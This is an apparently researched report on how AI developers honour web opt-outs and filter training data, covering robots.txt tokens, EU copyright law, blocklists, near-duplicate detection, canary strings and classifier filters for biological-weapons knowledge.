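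Cooper's second criticism is that the draft has no token for search, or for grounding and other uses at the moment of answering. Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, both signed up, so they could have offered an equally simple way to allow search and refuse training. Much of the industry's attention has also moved to uses at the moment of answering. A newspaper that loses readers because a chatbot summarizes today's article gains little from keeping that article out of a model released next year.

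The most serious objection to the token as a way of controlling what ends up in training data comes from Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for independent publishers. Abu-Fadel reports that he called it "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying text from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. A preference about how a page is used ought to apply however a company obtained the page. But to apply it to a purchased data set, someone has to look up the robots.txt file for each page, and the supplier may not have kept it. OpenAI could apply the token to public data sets, as it does with GPTBot refusals, but it has yet to publish details. Meta has not committed to the token. Bannister still thinks site owners should use it as one measure among many.

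Abu-Fadel also cites figures from ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI traffic on more than 50 publisher properties. In 30 days the four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests there, of which only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That low share doesn't show that the crawlers failed to check the file, because it still amounts to 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 per property per day, and a crawler may reuse its copy for 24 hours. It also doesn't show whether the crawlers followed the file's instructions.

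### Who refuses, and what is left

Refusals of AI crawlers through robots.txt rose sharply in 2023. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues documented the increase in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 web domains that feed public training sets. Within about a year, sites had fully restricted about 5% of all tokens in C4. The share was 28% among C4's most actively maintained and important sources, which developers most want.

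The contrast is sharpest among news sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, October 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of misinformation sites. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% disallowed at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI user agents on average, while the misinformation sites named fewer than one. The gap has grown quickly. In September 2023, only 23% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler.

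As a rough illustration, if a developer started with 1,000 reputable sites and 1,000 misinformation sites, all with equal amounts of text, and dropped every site that refuses at least one AI crawler, 400 reputable sites and 909 misinformation sites would remain. The reputable share of the text would fall from 50% to 31%. Actual training sets will differ because many sites refuse only some crawlers, quality filters remove some of the junk, and developers with money can license newspaper text. Developers who can't afford licences are more exposed to this shift, and they include many of the academic groups that try hardest to respect refusals.

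The shared token makes refusing easier for small sites that never kept up with crawler names, which could make refusals more representative of the web. But someone still has to edit the file, which favours large publishers.

### Text that companies have already collected

Like ordinary robots.txt rules, these signals don't apply retroactively by themselves. Under Illyes and Thomson's attachment draft, a change applies to a page only after the crawler has fetched the new robots.txt file and then fetched the page again. If CCBot saved the virologist's notes in 2023 and he refuses training today, the 2023 copy keeps its original status of "no preference".

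A developer can go further by removing sites that have since opted out from old crawls before training. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues measured the effect of this in their 2025 paper *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on web data with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The difference in general knowledge was close to zero. Models did worse in specialized fields, for example on biomedical questions when the data excluded the major publishers.

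That is good news for developers who want to respect refusals, although the models were very small by current standards and more sites have refused since January 2025. It is less welcome for site owners. If excluding thousands of sites doesn't reduce a model's knowledge, the model probably learned the same facts from other sites. Developers can therefore remove a source completely (the second of the five claims) and leave the model's knowledge (the fifth) almost unchanged.

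The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, used this approach for Apertus, a model released in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers applied robots.txt refusals retroactively, removing a site's pages from earlier crawls if the site had refused by their cut-off. This shows that the approach works at scale, at least for a developer that uses only openly available data. But it excludes material by web address, so copies on sites that refuse nothing can stay. A refusal made after the cut-off can affect only later models, because deleting a document from the data set does not change a model already trained on it.

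### What the signals mean in European law

In most of the world, opt-out signals are requests, and the vocabulary draft leaves open whether anyone must follow them. In the European Union, however, some have legal force.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyze them automatically (text and data mining), unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For works online, the reservation should be "machine-readable". Research organizations have a separate exception, which owners can't opt out of. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

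The EU's Code of Practice for these models makes the duty more specific. It is voluntary, but Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European developers have signed it. Signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respecting other machine-readable protocols that either have been adopted by a standards body or are state of the art and widely used by rights holders. The shared token might qualify as state of the art and widely used even if the IETF never approves it, so the number of publishers who add those three lines over the next year could matter legally as well as practically.

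Open Future (2024), a European think tank, noted that people disagreed about what counts as machine-readable, and for its own analysis left out refusals in press releases and in websites' terms and conditions. A list of named crawlers can also fail legally, as a Dutch case shows. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court heard a claim by the publisher DPG Media against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. DPG had refused several AI crawlers by name in its robots.txt file, but not the one HowardsHome used, and the court found that DPG had not validly reserved its rights against that company.

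German courts have considered whether an opt-out written in plain language counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while building a data set for training image models. The terms of the agency that hosted the picture prohibited automated downloading, in plain English. The Hamburg Regional Court decided for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, but suggested that such a sentence could be machine-readable, since software can now interpret it. In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal and took a stricter view, finding that he had not shown that machines could read and act on the sentence in 2021. On that reasoning, whether a sentence is machine-readable depends on the technology at the time of the download, so the same sentence might well bind a developer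 who collects the page today.

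## Blocking by lists of domains and words

A developer can keep its own list of domains or words and drop every page that matches, whether or not the site has refused to be included. Few developers write such a list from scratch, and many start from UT1, the public blocklist that Reflection uses to tag pages. Fabrice Prigent maintains UT1 at a university in Toulouse and updates it two or three times a week, with entries added by both people and automated programs. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), schools usually use it to control internet access.

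That origin largely determines what the list catches. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, used ten UT1 categories with about 4.6 million entries to build RefinedWeb, a public training set. About 99% of the entries are adult sites. The category for hate and racism has 390 entries. No category covers weapons or dangerous biology, so the retired virologist's blog is unlikely to be listed.

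Other lists exclude sites whose owners have opted out. Common Crawl publishes a registry of these sites and adds to it as requests arrive. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that the developers dropped web pages from any site whose robots.txt file disallowed CCBot as of July 2024. They also dropped sites with no robots.txt file, although the standard treats a missing file as permission.

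### How an address matches an entry

In the address `notes.example.com/virus/culture.html`, the host is notes.example.com, the registered domain is example.com, and the rest is the path. A list can work at any of these levels. The documentation for an open-source crawler filter from the Apache Software Foundation describes the usual options. A "host" rule applies only if the entire host name matches, while a "domain" rule also covers every subdomain. Either kind can be limited to certain paths.

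A pipeline that checks the wrong level of a domain name will miss entries on its list. The pipeline in *FLUX* looks up only the registered domain. If it treats blogspot.com as the registered domain, it will never match a UT1 entry for a single Blogspot blog. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes a model that answers searches with web addresses, avoids this by checking the host and every parent domain.

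An entry at too high a domain level does more damage. In September 2022, Common Crawl added a faulty configuration to its exclusion list that blocked 23 domain endings, including co.uk, com.br and co.jp, under which many British, Brazilian and Japanese organizations register their sites. According to Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded*, it did not fix the mistake until October 2023, and some crawls lack those sites.

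Many pipelines also look for words in the address, which can catch sites that nobody has listed. Penedo and colleagues used three word lists. The most explicit words block an address wherever they appear, even if dots or hyphens split them up. Words such as "porn" count only as whole words. Ambiguous words such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort" block an address only if at least two of them appear, so a page on sex education can stay. They also left out short strings that occur inside harmless words, as "ass" does in "massachusetts".

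These rules usually remove little. In a sample of Common Crawl, the UT1 lookup in *FLUX* removed 0.26% of tokens, and three word rules together removed another 0.08%. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says its address filter removed roughly 1% of the pool. It reuses the word lists from FineWeb and RefinedWeb, along with any mistakes in them. None of these percentages measures recall, the share of the targeted material that the rules catch.

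### RefinedWeb's trial run

To check the list, Penedo and colleagues ran it on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%. Each entry matched between 1 and 79,000 pages. The researchers inspected by hand every entry with more than 4,000 matches and took the harmless ones off the list, including pop culture news sites and blogging platforms. Fewer than 100 domains were listed wrongly, but they accounted for "a significant portion" of everything the list removed.

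A few entries can matter a lot because some domains have far more pages than others. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.16 billion pages from 36 million registered domains, an average of 60 each. The same crawl included 19.4 million pages from blogspot.com, about as many as 320,000 average domains. Wrongly listing Blogspot could therefore affect more pages than correctly listing hundreds of thousands of small sites.

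Penedo and colleagues don't say how large the "significant portion" was. If 80 entries were wrong and each matched 20,000 pages, they would account for 1.6 million of the 6.04 million removed pages. More than 99.99% of the entries would be correct, but the list's precision, which counts pages, would be only 74%. A random sample of 1,000 entries would have about a 2% chance of including any of the 80.

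Sorting the entries by number of matches is a much better way to find such mistakes. The entries matched 6.04 million pages in total, so at most 1,510 of them can have matched more than 4,000 pages each, and people can check that many by hand. Wrong entries below the cut-off stay on the list. People using this method also check only pages that the list removed, so they can improve its precision but can't find anything it missed.

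### Missing domains and mixed platforms

A list can't block a site until someone has noticed the site and added it. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compares three blocklists, one of them the malware list from Toulouse. The Toulouse list contained 665 of the 2,009 domain names that the other two had in common, or about a third. The three lists track somewhat different threats, so this is only a rough measure of recall, but it suggests that a developer who relies on one list will miss many malicious sites.

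Forums, code hosts, blogging platforms and preprint servers present a different problem because they keep wanted and unwanted text under one domain. Blogspot, for example, had 243,824 separate hosts in the December 2025 crawl, most of them presumably individual blogs. Suppose 100 of those blogs contain practical notes on growing dangerous viruses, each has 80 pages, including 20 target documents, and the developer has found 60 of the blogs.

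| Rule | Target pages removed | Target pages left | Other pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Block blogspot.com | 2,000 | 0 | About 19.4 million |
| Block the 60 known blogs by host | 1,200 | 800 | 3,600 |
| Block the target pages on those blogs by path | 1,200 | 800 | 0 |

Blocking the whole platform would remove nearly 10,000 other pages for every target page. Blocking by host or path is far more precise, but it leaves in the 40 blogs that nobody found.

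How precisely a developer can block material also depends on how the platform builds its addresses. Substack, a newsletter service, had 41,284 hosts in the crawl, so a rule that blocks one host can often block a single author. GitHub's main domain had almost as many pages as Substack but only 42 hosts, because its addresses put the author's name in the path. Preprint servers often number their papers, so the address doesn't show the subject. To block only the dangerous papers, someone would have to read them first and list them one by one.

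Developers sometimes block whole platforms to avoid duplicating data, not to keep out unwanted content. Penedo and colleagues blocked arxiv.org, github.com, reddit.com, wikipedia.org and a dozen other domains so that RefinedWeb wouldn't duplicate curated collections that other developers might combine with it. The Lucie developers dropped web pages from philpapers.org and theses.fr because their training set already included data from those sites. A model can therefore train on a lot of text from a site that its developer has blocked in the web data.

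### Word lists applied to the text

Developers can also apply a word list to the text itself, which avoids the problem of mixed platforms. The best-known case is C4, which Google researchers built from an April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. They dropped every document that contained any term from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Like UT1, the list came from elsewhere, and it was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

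Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the word list to see what the list had removed. The corpus grew from 365 million to 395 million documents, and from 156 billion to 198 billion tokens. The list had removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that stayed.

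One likely reason is that a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. If each word has probability p of being on the list, independently of the others, a document of n words goes with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one word in every 20,000 is on the list, a rule that removes any document containing a listed word will remove 2% of 400-word documents, 7% of 1,400-word documents, and 98% of 80,000-word novels. In practice, swear words cluster, so the effect is weaker, but the rule still removes books and long reports more often than short documents.

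Dodge and colleagues then sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The list was also meant to catch hateful and other offensive text, so its precision was probably somewhat higher than 31%, but it evidently removed a lot of ordinary writing.

The list also removed writing in some dialects far more often than in others. The researchers estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on tweets. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets may mislabel web pages, but it would have to mislabel many of them to explain such a gap.

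Mentions of sexual orientation also made removal more likely. When Dodge and colleagues read a sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was the kind of text the list was meant to catch, but the researchers still recommended against using blocklists on web data, partly because hateful and lewd text may not contain any of the listed words.

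In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested the same word list on samples from a 2024 crawl, looking at sentences that name people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. The list removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. These figures are much lower than Dodge and colleagues', at least partly because one bad word removes only a sentence here instead of a whole document.

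Some recent open projects have moved away from the one-word rule, but the Lucie developers still removed documents with toxic words from part of their web data. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-English model, uses the same list of bad words but removes a text only if the share of profane words exceeds a threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a list of terms from dangerous biology. If a document contains at least two of them, it is either dropped or sent to a classifier.

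The *FLUX* pipeline dropped the C4 word list and mostly deletes bad lines instead of whole documents. It kept 16% more text than an earlier version that used the list, and a small test model trained on the result scored 45.45 instead of 44.24 on a set of benchmarks. The pipeline also changed several other rules at the same time, so these differences can't be attributed to the list alone.

### What lists do well

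Despite these errors, lists are useful because they take little compute and are easy to inspect. Every removal traces back to a particular entry, so Penedo and colleagues could correct their list by hand, and Common Crawl could later publish exactly which endings it had blocked and when. A developer using a classifier can see that a document scored too high, but usually can't point to a line that needs deleting.

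A list also gives the same result every time if the developer saves the version it used. Saving the version matters with UT1, which changes several times a week. The Octen-WebGR developers publish each removal from their table of addresses as a numbered change, so anyone can reconstruct the table as it was at a given time.

These properties make lists well suited to proving the second of the five claims, that no document came from an excluded address. If the developer has kept the source address of every document, it can compare every address with the list and show that none matches, without sampling or judging what a text means. This check doesn't rule out copies of excluded documents on unlisted domains.

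An outsider can repeat the check only if the developer publishes both the list and the source addresses. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers don't release the scripts needed to reproduce their filters.

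## How excluded text returns through copies, archives and data suppliers

A developer can drop every page from a blocked domain and still train on what the site published, because other people copy it. Suppose the virologist has disallowed every AI crawler and every developer has his blog on its blocklist. A science newsletter has already syndicated one of his posts, a forum user has quoted several paragraphs, and an admirer keeps a complete copy of the blog (a mirror) on another server. The Internet Archive has snapshots of the blog, CCBot collected it in 2023, and a data company sells a set of biology pages that includes it.

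CCBot's copy keeps the original address, so a developer who filters Common Crawl by address can still drop it. The copies in the newsletter, on the forum and on the mirror have different addresses, so a filter for the blog's address misses them. The Internet Archive's version has an archive.org address with the blog's address in the path, so a rule that checks only the host misses it too. The data company may not have kept any addresses to filter by.

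Other copies don't keep his wording. A student translates the notes into Portuguese, or a textbook author paraphrases them. A chatbot trained on the notes explains the method to a user, who posts the answer online.

### Archives and earlier crawls

Many sites refused Common Crawl only long after it had started collecting their pages. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, a study by Cui, Zha and colleagues presented in October 2025, measured how long popular sites took to name each crawler in robots.txt. The median for GPTBot was 27 days after OpenAI announced it. For Common Crawl's CCBot, the median was 5,251 days, or more than 14 years, after the crawler first appeared.

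Publishers also dispute what the archive contains. In November 2025 The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl had been supplying paywalled news articles to AI developers, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl replied that it doesn't go behind paywalls or log in to websites, and that it complies with removal requests. Both accounts could be accurate, because some paywalls send the whole article and rely on the reader's browser to hide it. A crawler that saves the server's response gets the full text of those articles without logging in.

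The Atlantic also accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers who had asked it to remove their articles. Common Crawl replied that nobody there had claimed the removal work was "instantaneous or complete", according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Press Gazette reports that Digital Content Next, a trade body for large US publishers, has sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter that also demands the removal of its members' existing content. Even a complete removal would not change data sets such as C4 and FineWeb, which other organizations built from earlier crawls.

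Publishers see a similar gap in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* reports that a 2023 Washington Post analysis found Internet Archive data in major AI training sets. The New York Times began a "hard block" in late 2025, and a later article, *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, reports that hundreds of local outlets have done the same. Still, among the roughly 500 publishers that IPTC tracks, about 11% disallow each of the Internet Archive's two crawlers, compared with 41% that disallow Common Crawl's CCBot.

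The Internet Archive defends itself in its *FAQ publishers blocking the Wayback Machine*, saying that it limits request rates and watches for scraping. Blocking the archive does more unintended harm than blocking GPTBot, because local reporters rely on it for articles from newspapers that have closed.

A publisher knows even less about private suppliers. Providers filling in the EU's summary template are meant to say which opt-outs they respect, including those honoured by third parties that supplied data. In its answer for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes only how ClaudeBot behaves, although Anthropic also trained the model on Common Crawl and private data sets. Anthropic may well apply opt-outs to that data too, but a publisher can't tell from the summary.

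### Copies on sites the owner doesn't control

The composer Ed Newton-Rex (2024) argues in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that no opt-out can cover every copy of a work. He divides opt-outs into two types. Location-based opt-outs, such as robots.txt, apply to web addresses, so they work only on domains the owner controls. A photographer can't change the robots.txt file of a site that runs an advertisement with her picture in it, and a newspaper can't opt out screenshots of its articles on social media. Unit-based opt-outs are attached to the file itself, but they are easy to remove and can't be attached to plain text.

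He also considers a central directory of refused works, with software that scans data sets for matches. He thinks it would fail because the software would miss altered versions, lyrics inside a recording and text inside a screenshot. He concludes that developers should train only on works whose owners have opted in.

Spawning, a company that runs an opt-out registry, describes a partial solution in *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*. Large image data sets such as LAION-5B are tables of image addresses and captions, so each developer downloads the images itself before training. Spawning's software checks each address against the registry during the download, so an opt-out can take effect even when the table is years old. An owner can also register the address of a picture on somebody else's site, which robots.txt doesn't allow.

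Spawning concedes that a work hosted in several places needs a separate entry for each, so the owner still has to find every copy. The approach also suits images much better than text. A text data set such as FineWeb contains the text itself, so there is no later download at which to check a registry, and a paragraph quoted in a forum post has no web address of its own.

Newton-Rex is right that nobody can guarantee the removal of every copy. But an opt-in rule would have much the same problem. If a forum licenses its users' posts to an AI developer, the developer also gets the newspaper articles those users pasted in.

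### Conflicting rules and refusals in the wrong place

Cui and colleagues looked for signs of these routes in 582,281 robots.txt files that they collected from popular sites in April 2024. About 7% of the files named at least one of 18 crawlers linked to AI companies or their suppliers. In 74 files, the owner had mistakenly written "Disallow: *" instead of "Disallow: /", and a widely used parser treats the faulty version as permission to fetch everything.

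They then compared each site's rules for 11 AI companies' crawlers with its rule for CCBot. In 5,880 cases, about one in six of the sites they compared, the site let one crawler fetch everything and the other nothing. For example, 1,583 sites, including that of the academic publisher Elsevier, blocked GPTBot but gave CCBot full access. Text from these sites could reach OpenAI through Common Crawl, except where OpenAI also applies GPTBot blocks to public data sets.

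The total of 5,880 probably overstates the number of owners who meant to refuse AI training but left a gap. More than half of the cases involve PetalBot, a Huawei crawler that owners may have blocked for reasons unrelated to AI. Other owners may have let CCBot in because they want to support a public archive.

The researchers also found 108 sites whose terms of service or similar documents forbid AI training. FineWeb contains 197,151 pages from 75 of them. Many of the owners had stated their refusal only in those documents, so CCBot didn't necessarily disobey robots.txt. Of the 98 sites in the main comparison, 18 allowed every AI crawler, and none disallowed all of the crawlers that gather training data.

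In a smaller test in March 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT to summarize a disallowed page on their own server. Its user-triggered fetcher, ChatGPT-User, requested robots.txt and fetched the page within the same second. Four months earlier, in the test by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT's fetcher had read the file and obeyed it. OpenAI may therefore have changed the fetcher well before December 2025, when it dropped its promise of compliance.

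### What memorized sentences can prove

Cui and colleagues also tested whether models had memorized text from sites that refuse AI crawlers. They took 2,622 sentences from 14 such sites, using Google searches to leave out sentences that also appeared elsewhere. They gave each model one sentence from an article and asked for the next. An answer counted as memorized if its similarity to the original scored at least 0.83, where 1 is an exact match.

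Cui and colleagues report 382 memorized sentences for closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, and 93 for open models. But elsewhere the paper gives 83 for open models, and its breakdown by model adds up to 305 for closed models and 83 for open ones. These totals count a sentence once for each model that reproduced it. In the breakdown, Gemini 1.0 Pro has the most, with 112 of the 1,796 sentences it was given.

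The results for closed models are weaker evidence than they look. The prompt listed words that the next sentence had to include, which the researchers took from the real next sentence. After each failed attempt, they also banned the wrong words the model had used. A fluent model that had never seen the article could sometimes put the words in the right order. Claude 3 Haiku once reproduced the formatting tags around a heading, but the tags may have been in the list of required words.

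The researchers used a different procedure for the open models and validated it on OPT, an older model whose training data is partly known. None of the sentences written after OPT's training passed the threshold, while 4.6% of those from its training data did. A match from an open model is therefore good evidence of memorization, but the lack of a match is little evidence against it. The researchers report no such check for the prompt they used on closed models.

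Even if every match is genuine, none shows that a crawler disobeyed a site's exclusion rules. All the sentences in the closed-model test date from before May 10, 2023. The crawler name anthropic-ai first appeared on May 18, GPTBot in August and Google-Extended in September, so no site could have refused these crawlers by name when it published the sentences.

The model's output also looks the same whether GPTBot ignored a rule, visited before the owner wrote it, or never collected the text, which OpenAI could have got from a supplier or a forum post. The Google searches make it less likely that a public page held a copy, but they don't cover private data sets or pages that have since disappeared. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that data-sharing agreements and resellers could explain some of the matches.

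Ken Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, illustrates the usual accusation with a journalist who enters the first half of an article into a model and gets the second half back word for word. The New York Times submitted such examples from GPT-4 in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. They may be good evidence that the text was in the training data, but no one can tell from them who supplied it.

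A better test of obedience to a site's refusal would use sentences the site first published after refusing. Those sentences could not have come from visits before the refusal, though they could still have come from a supplier's copy.

### Finding near-copies with MinHash

Since addresses don't identify copies, developers can compare the texts themselves. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so many pipelines use MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers. It works like this:

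1. Split each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number that appear in either.
2. Use a hash function to turn every run into a random-looking number, and keep only the smallest number for each document. The run with the smallest number is equally likely to be any of the runs in the two documents. The two minimums agree if both documents contain that run, so the chance that they agree is s.
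3. Repeat this with many different hash functions, and sort the results into b bands of r numbers each.
4. Treat two documents as near-duplicates if all r numbers agree in at least one band.

All r numbers in a given band agree with probability sʳ. The chance that this fails in every band is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

When MinHash uses 14 bands of 8 numbers, two documents with a similarity of 0.75 have about a 10% chance (0.75⁸) of agreeing in a given band. They have about a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) of agreeing in none, so MinHash matches them about 77% of the time. At a similarity of 0.5, the chance of agreeing in a given band falls to 0.4%, and the chance of a match to about 5%.

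This sharp drop is useful for removing duplicates, since it leaves merely related documents alone, but it is less useful for finding excluded text. The table shows how different kinds of copying affect an article, assuming that any added text is unrelated and any changed words are spread at random.

| What the copy looks like | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy, plus a ninth as much other text | 0.90 | Over 99.9% |
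| Full copy, plus a third as much other text | 0.75 | 77% |
| One word in 20 changed | 0.63 | 30% |
| Full copy, plus an equal amount of other text | 0.50 | 5% |
| Full copy, plus one and a half times as much other text | 0.40 | 0.9% |
| Translation | Near 0 | Near 0 |

MinHash will usually miss a complete, word-for-word copy of an excluded article if it sits in a long forum thread. A developer can fix that by measuring what share of the article's runs of words appear on the page, however long the page is, as Reflection does for test questions. Both methods compare runs of words, so both are weak at detecting translations and paraphrases, as Liu points out for MinHash. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studies the same problem with reworded test questions.

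Removing duplicates also normally keeps one copy from each group, whereas excluding a document means removing every copy. The order of the steps can therefore decide whether the text stays in. Suppose the virologist's blog and a mirror contain the same post. The post disappears only if the developer removes duplicates first and happens to keep the blog's copy, which the blocklist then deletes. Otherwise, the mirror's copy stays.

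To search deliberately for an excluded text, a developer needs a copy of it. If every crawler has obeyed the virologist's robots.txt file from the first day, the developer has nothing to compare the mirror with. The owner could supply the text, or only its MinHash numbers, but he would have to trust the developer with them, and someone would have to organize this for millions of sites. If developers collected the site themselves to find its copies, they would violate the owner's request.

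### Refusals inside the file

An owner can also put the refusal in the work itself, so that it travels with each copy. IPTC tracks two such marks for images. One is a data-mining field in the image's metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file. The other is a statement in a C2PA manifest, a record of where the file came from. This statement can either refuse or permit training.

Both marks survive if someone copies the file unchanged, but not if they take a screenshot. Websites can also delete metadata from uploads. Newton-Rex gives the example of X, which removes EXIF data, a common type of image metadata. Image data sets often list only web addresses, so a developer can't see a mark inside the file until after downloading the image.

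Publishers have been slow to use anything beyond robots.txt. Of the publishers in IPTC's tracker that disallow GPTBot, only 4% also provide a tdmrep.json file, a site-wide signal designed for European law. Embedding marks in images takes at least as much work as providing this file, because the publisher has to mark every image.

### Canary strings

Plain text has no metadata, so a request to exclude it has to be part of the text. A canary string is a long, unique code that an author puts in a document to ask AI developers to leave it out of training data. BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks from 2022, includes one in its files, and many later benchmarks reuse that string or add their own. Safety researchers also add canaries to texts they fear would teach models to misbehave. Because nobody could guess a canary, a model that recites one without searching the web has almost certainly seen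 it in training.

Several models can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This doesn't prove that they were trained on the test tasks, because blog posts about the benchmark can contain the string too. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4, which also reproduced large portions of the code for several of the 19 tasks that testers tried.

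Google searches Gemini's training data for benchmark questions instead of filtering on canaries. In the comments under the LessWrong post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini calls this the stronger method because it also catches forum threads that discuss a question without including the canary. People who copy a question rarely copy the canary at the top of the file. The post's author objects that Google can search only for benchmarks it has thought of. The two methods miss different documents, so it makes sense to use both, which the commenter would also prefer.

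It is harder to explain how the canary reached Claude Opus 4.5. In the system card, the report published with the model, Anthropic says it drops documents that contain canaries and documents that closely match a test. Even so, it found reworded competition questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data, and it attributes some of the misses to formatting differences. A line break or a missing hyphen may have let the canary through in the same way. The canary could also have come from text written by an earlier Claude model that could already reproduce it.

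Filters also have to know which codes to look for. Anthropic names two, from BIG-bench and the Alignment Research Center. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, has its own code, which a filter for those two would miss. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses its canary code mainly to detect leaks. Its check accepts near matches as well as exact ones, in case a model gets a character wrong. But the same code is in both its public repository and its private test questions, so a model that recites it may only have read the public files. A separate code for each would have shown which had leaked.

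*MedPhysBench* also has a safeguard that doesn't depend on AI developers. It generates its questions from a secret key when someone runs the test, and if the questions leak, its makers can produce a new set with a new key. That works for calculations whose numbers can be changed, but the virologist can't do the same with his notes.

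## Filtering by content: how classifiers decide and what they miss

A filter based on content could remove the virologist's notes wherever they appear, even in a paraphrase. Developers build one by training a classifier, like those that score text for quality, to recognize unwanted content. The training requires examples of the kind of text to remove, but not the particular text, so the filter can remove notes that nobody at the company has seen.

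### From a definition to a threshold

Developers build a classifier filter in five steps:

1. Define the target. The developer can write a policy listing the topics to remove, or pick a test and treat whatever would help a model pass it as the target.
2. Label examples. Experts, or a larger model with instructions, mark thousands of documents as targets or harmless.
3. Train a small model to reproduce the labels. It has to be small because it may need to read billions of documents.
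4. Score every document. If a document is too long for the classifier, the developer can split it and use the highest score of any part.
5. Choose a threshold and drop every document that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more targets, but also more harmless text.

Suppose a collection holds 1 billion documents, and 1% of them are targets. At the chosen threshold, the classifier flags 98% of the targets and 1.2% of the harmless documents.

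| | In the collection | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10,000,000 | 9,800,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmless documents | 990,000,000 | 11,880,000 | 978,120,000 |

The filter removes about 21.7 million documents with a precision of 45%, so more than half of the documents it removes are harmless. It still leaves 200,000 target documents in the data.

If a lower threshold raised recall to 99% but flagged 3% of the harmless documents, leakage would fall to 100,000 documents. The developer would lose another 17.8 million harmless documents, about 178 for each additional target document removed, and precision would drop to 25%.

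Many developers judge a classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R). In this example, F1 falls from 0.62 to 0.40 when the developer lowers the threshold, so someone tuning for F1 would reject the lower threshold even though it halves the leakage. Tuning for F1 makes sense if losing a good document is about as bad as keeping a bad one, but not if the classifier is meant to remove instructions for making a weapon.

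### A keyword list backed by a classifier

The most detailed public test of such a filter is *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads such a model can train it further to remove the safeguards its developer added at the end of training.

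They targeted the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover topics close to biological weapons, such as how to modify viruses.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted from 15,231 papers on the target topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. The rest go to the second stage, ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Because most of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, they also had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to teach the classifier other styles.

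Two-stage filtering of all the data, including building the filter, added 0.83% to the compute needed to train a model.

On the researchers' test documents, the keyword list alone had 98% recall and 44% precision. These figures resemble those in the worked example, but 36% of the test documents were targets, compared with 1% in the example. To have 44% precision, the list must have flagged about 69% of the harmless test documents. Many of the harmless documents were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged, so they were much harder to classify than ordinary web text. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall on the training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

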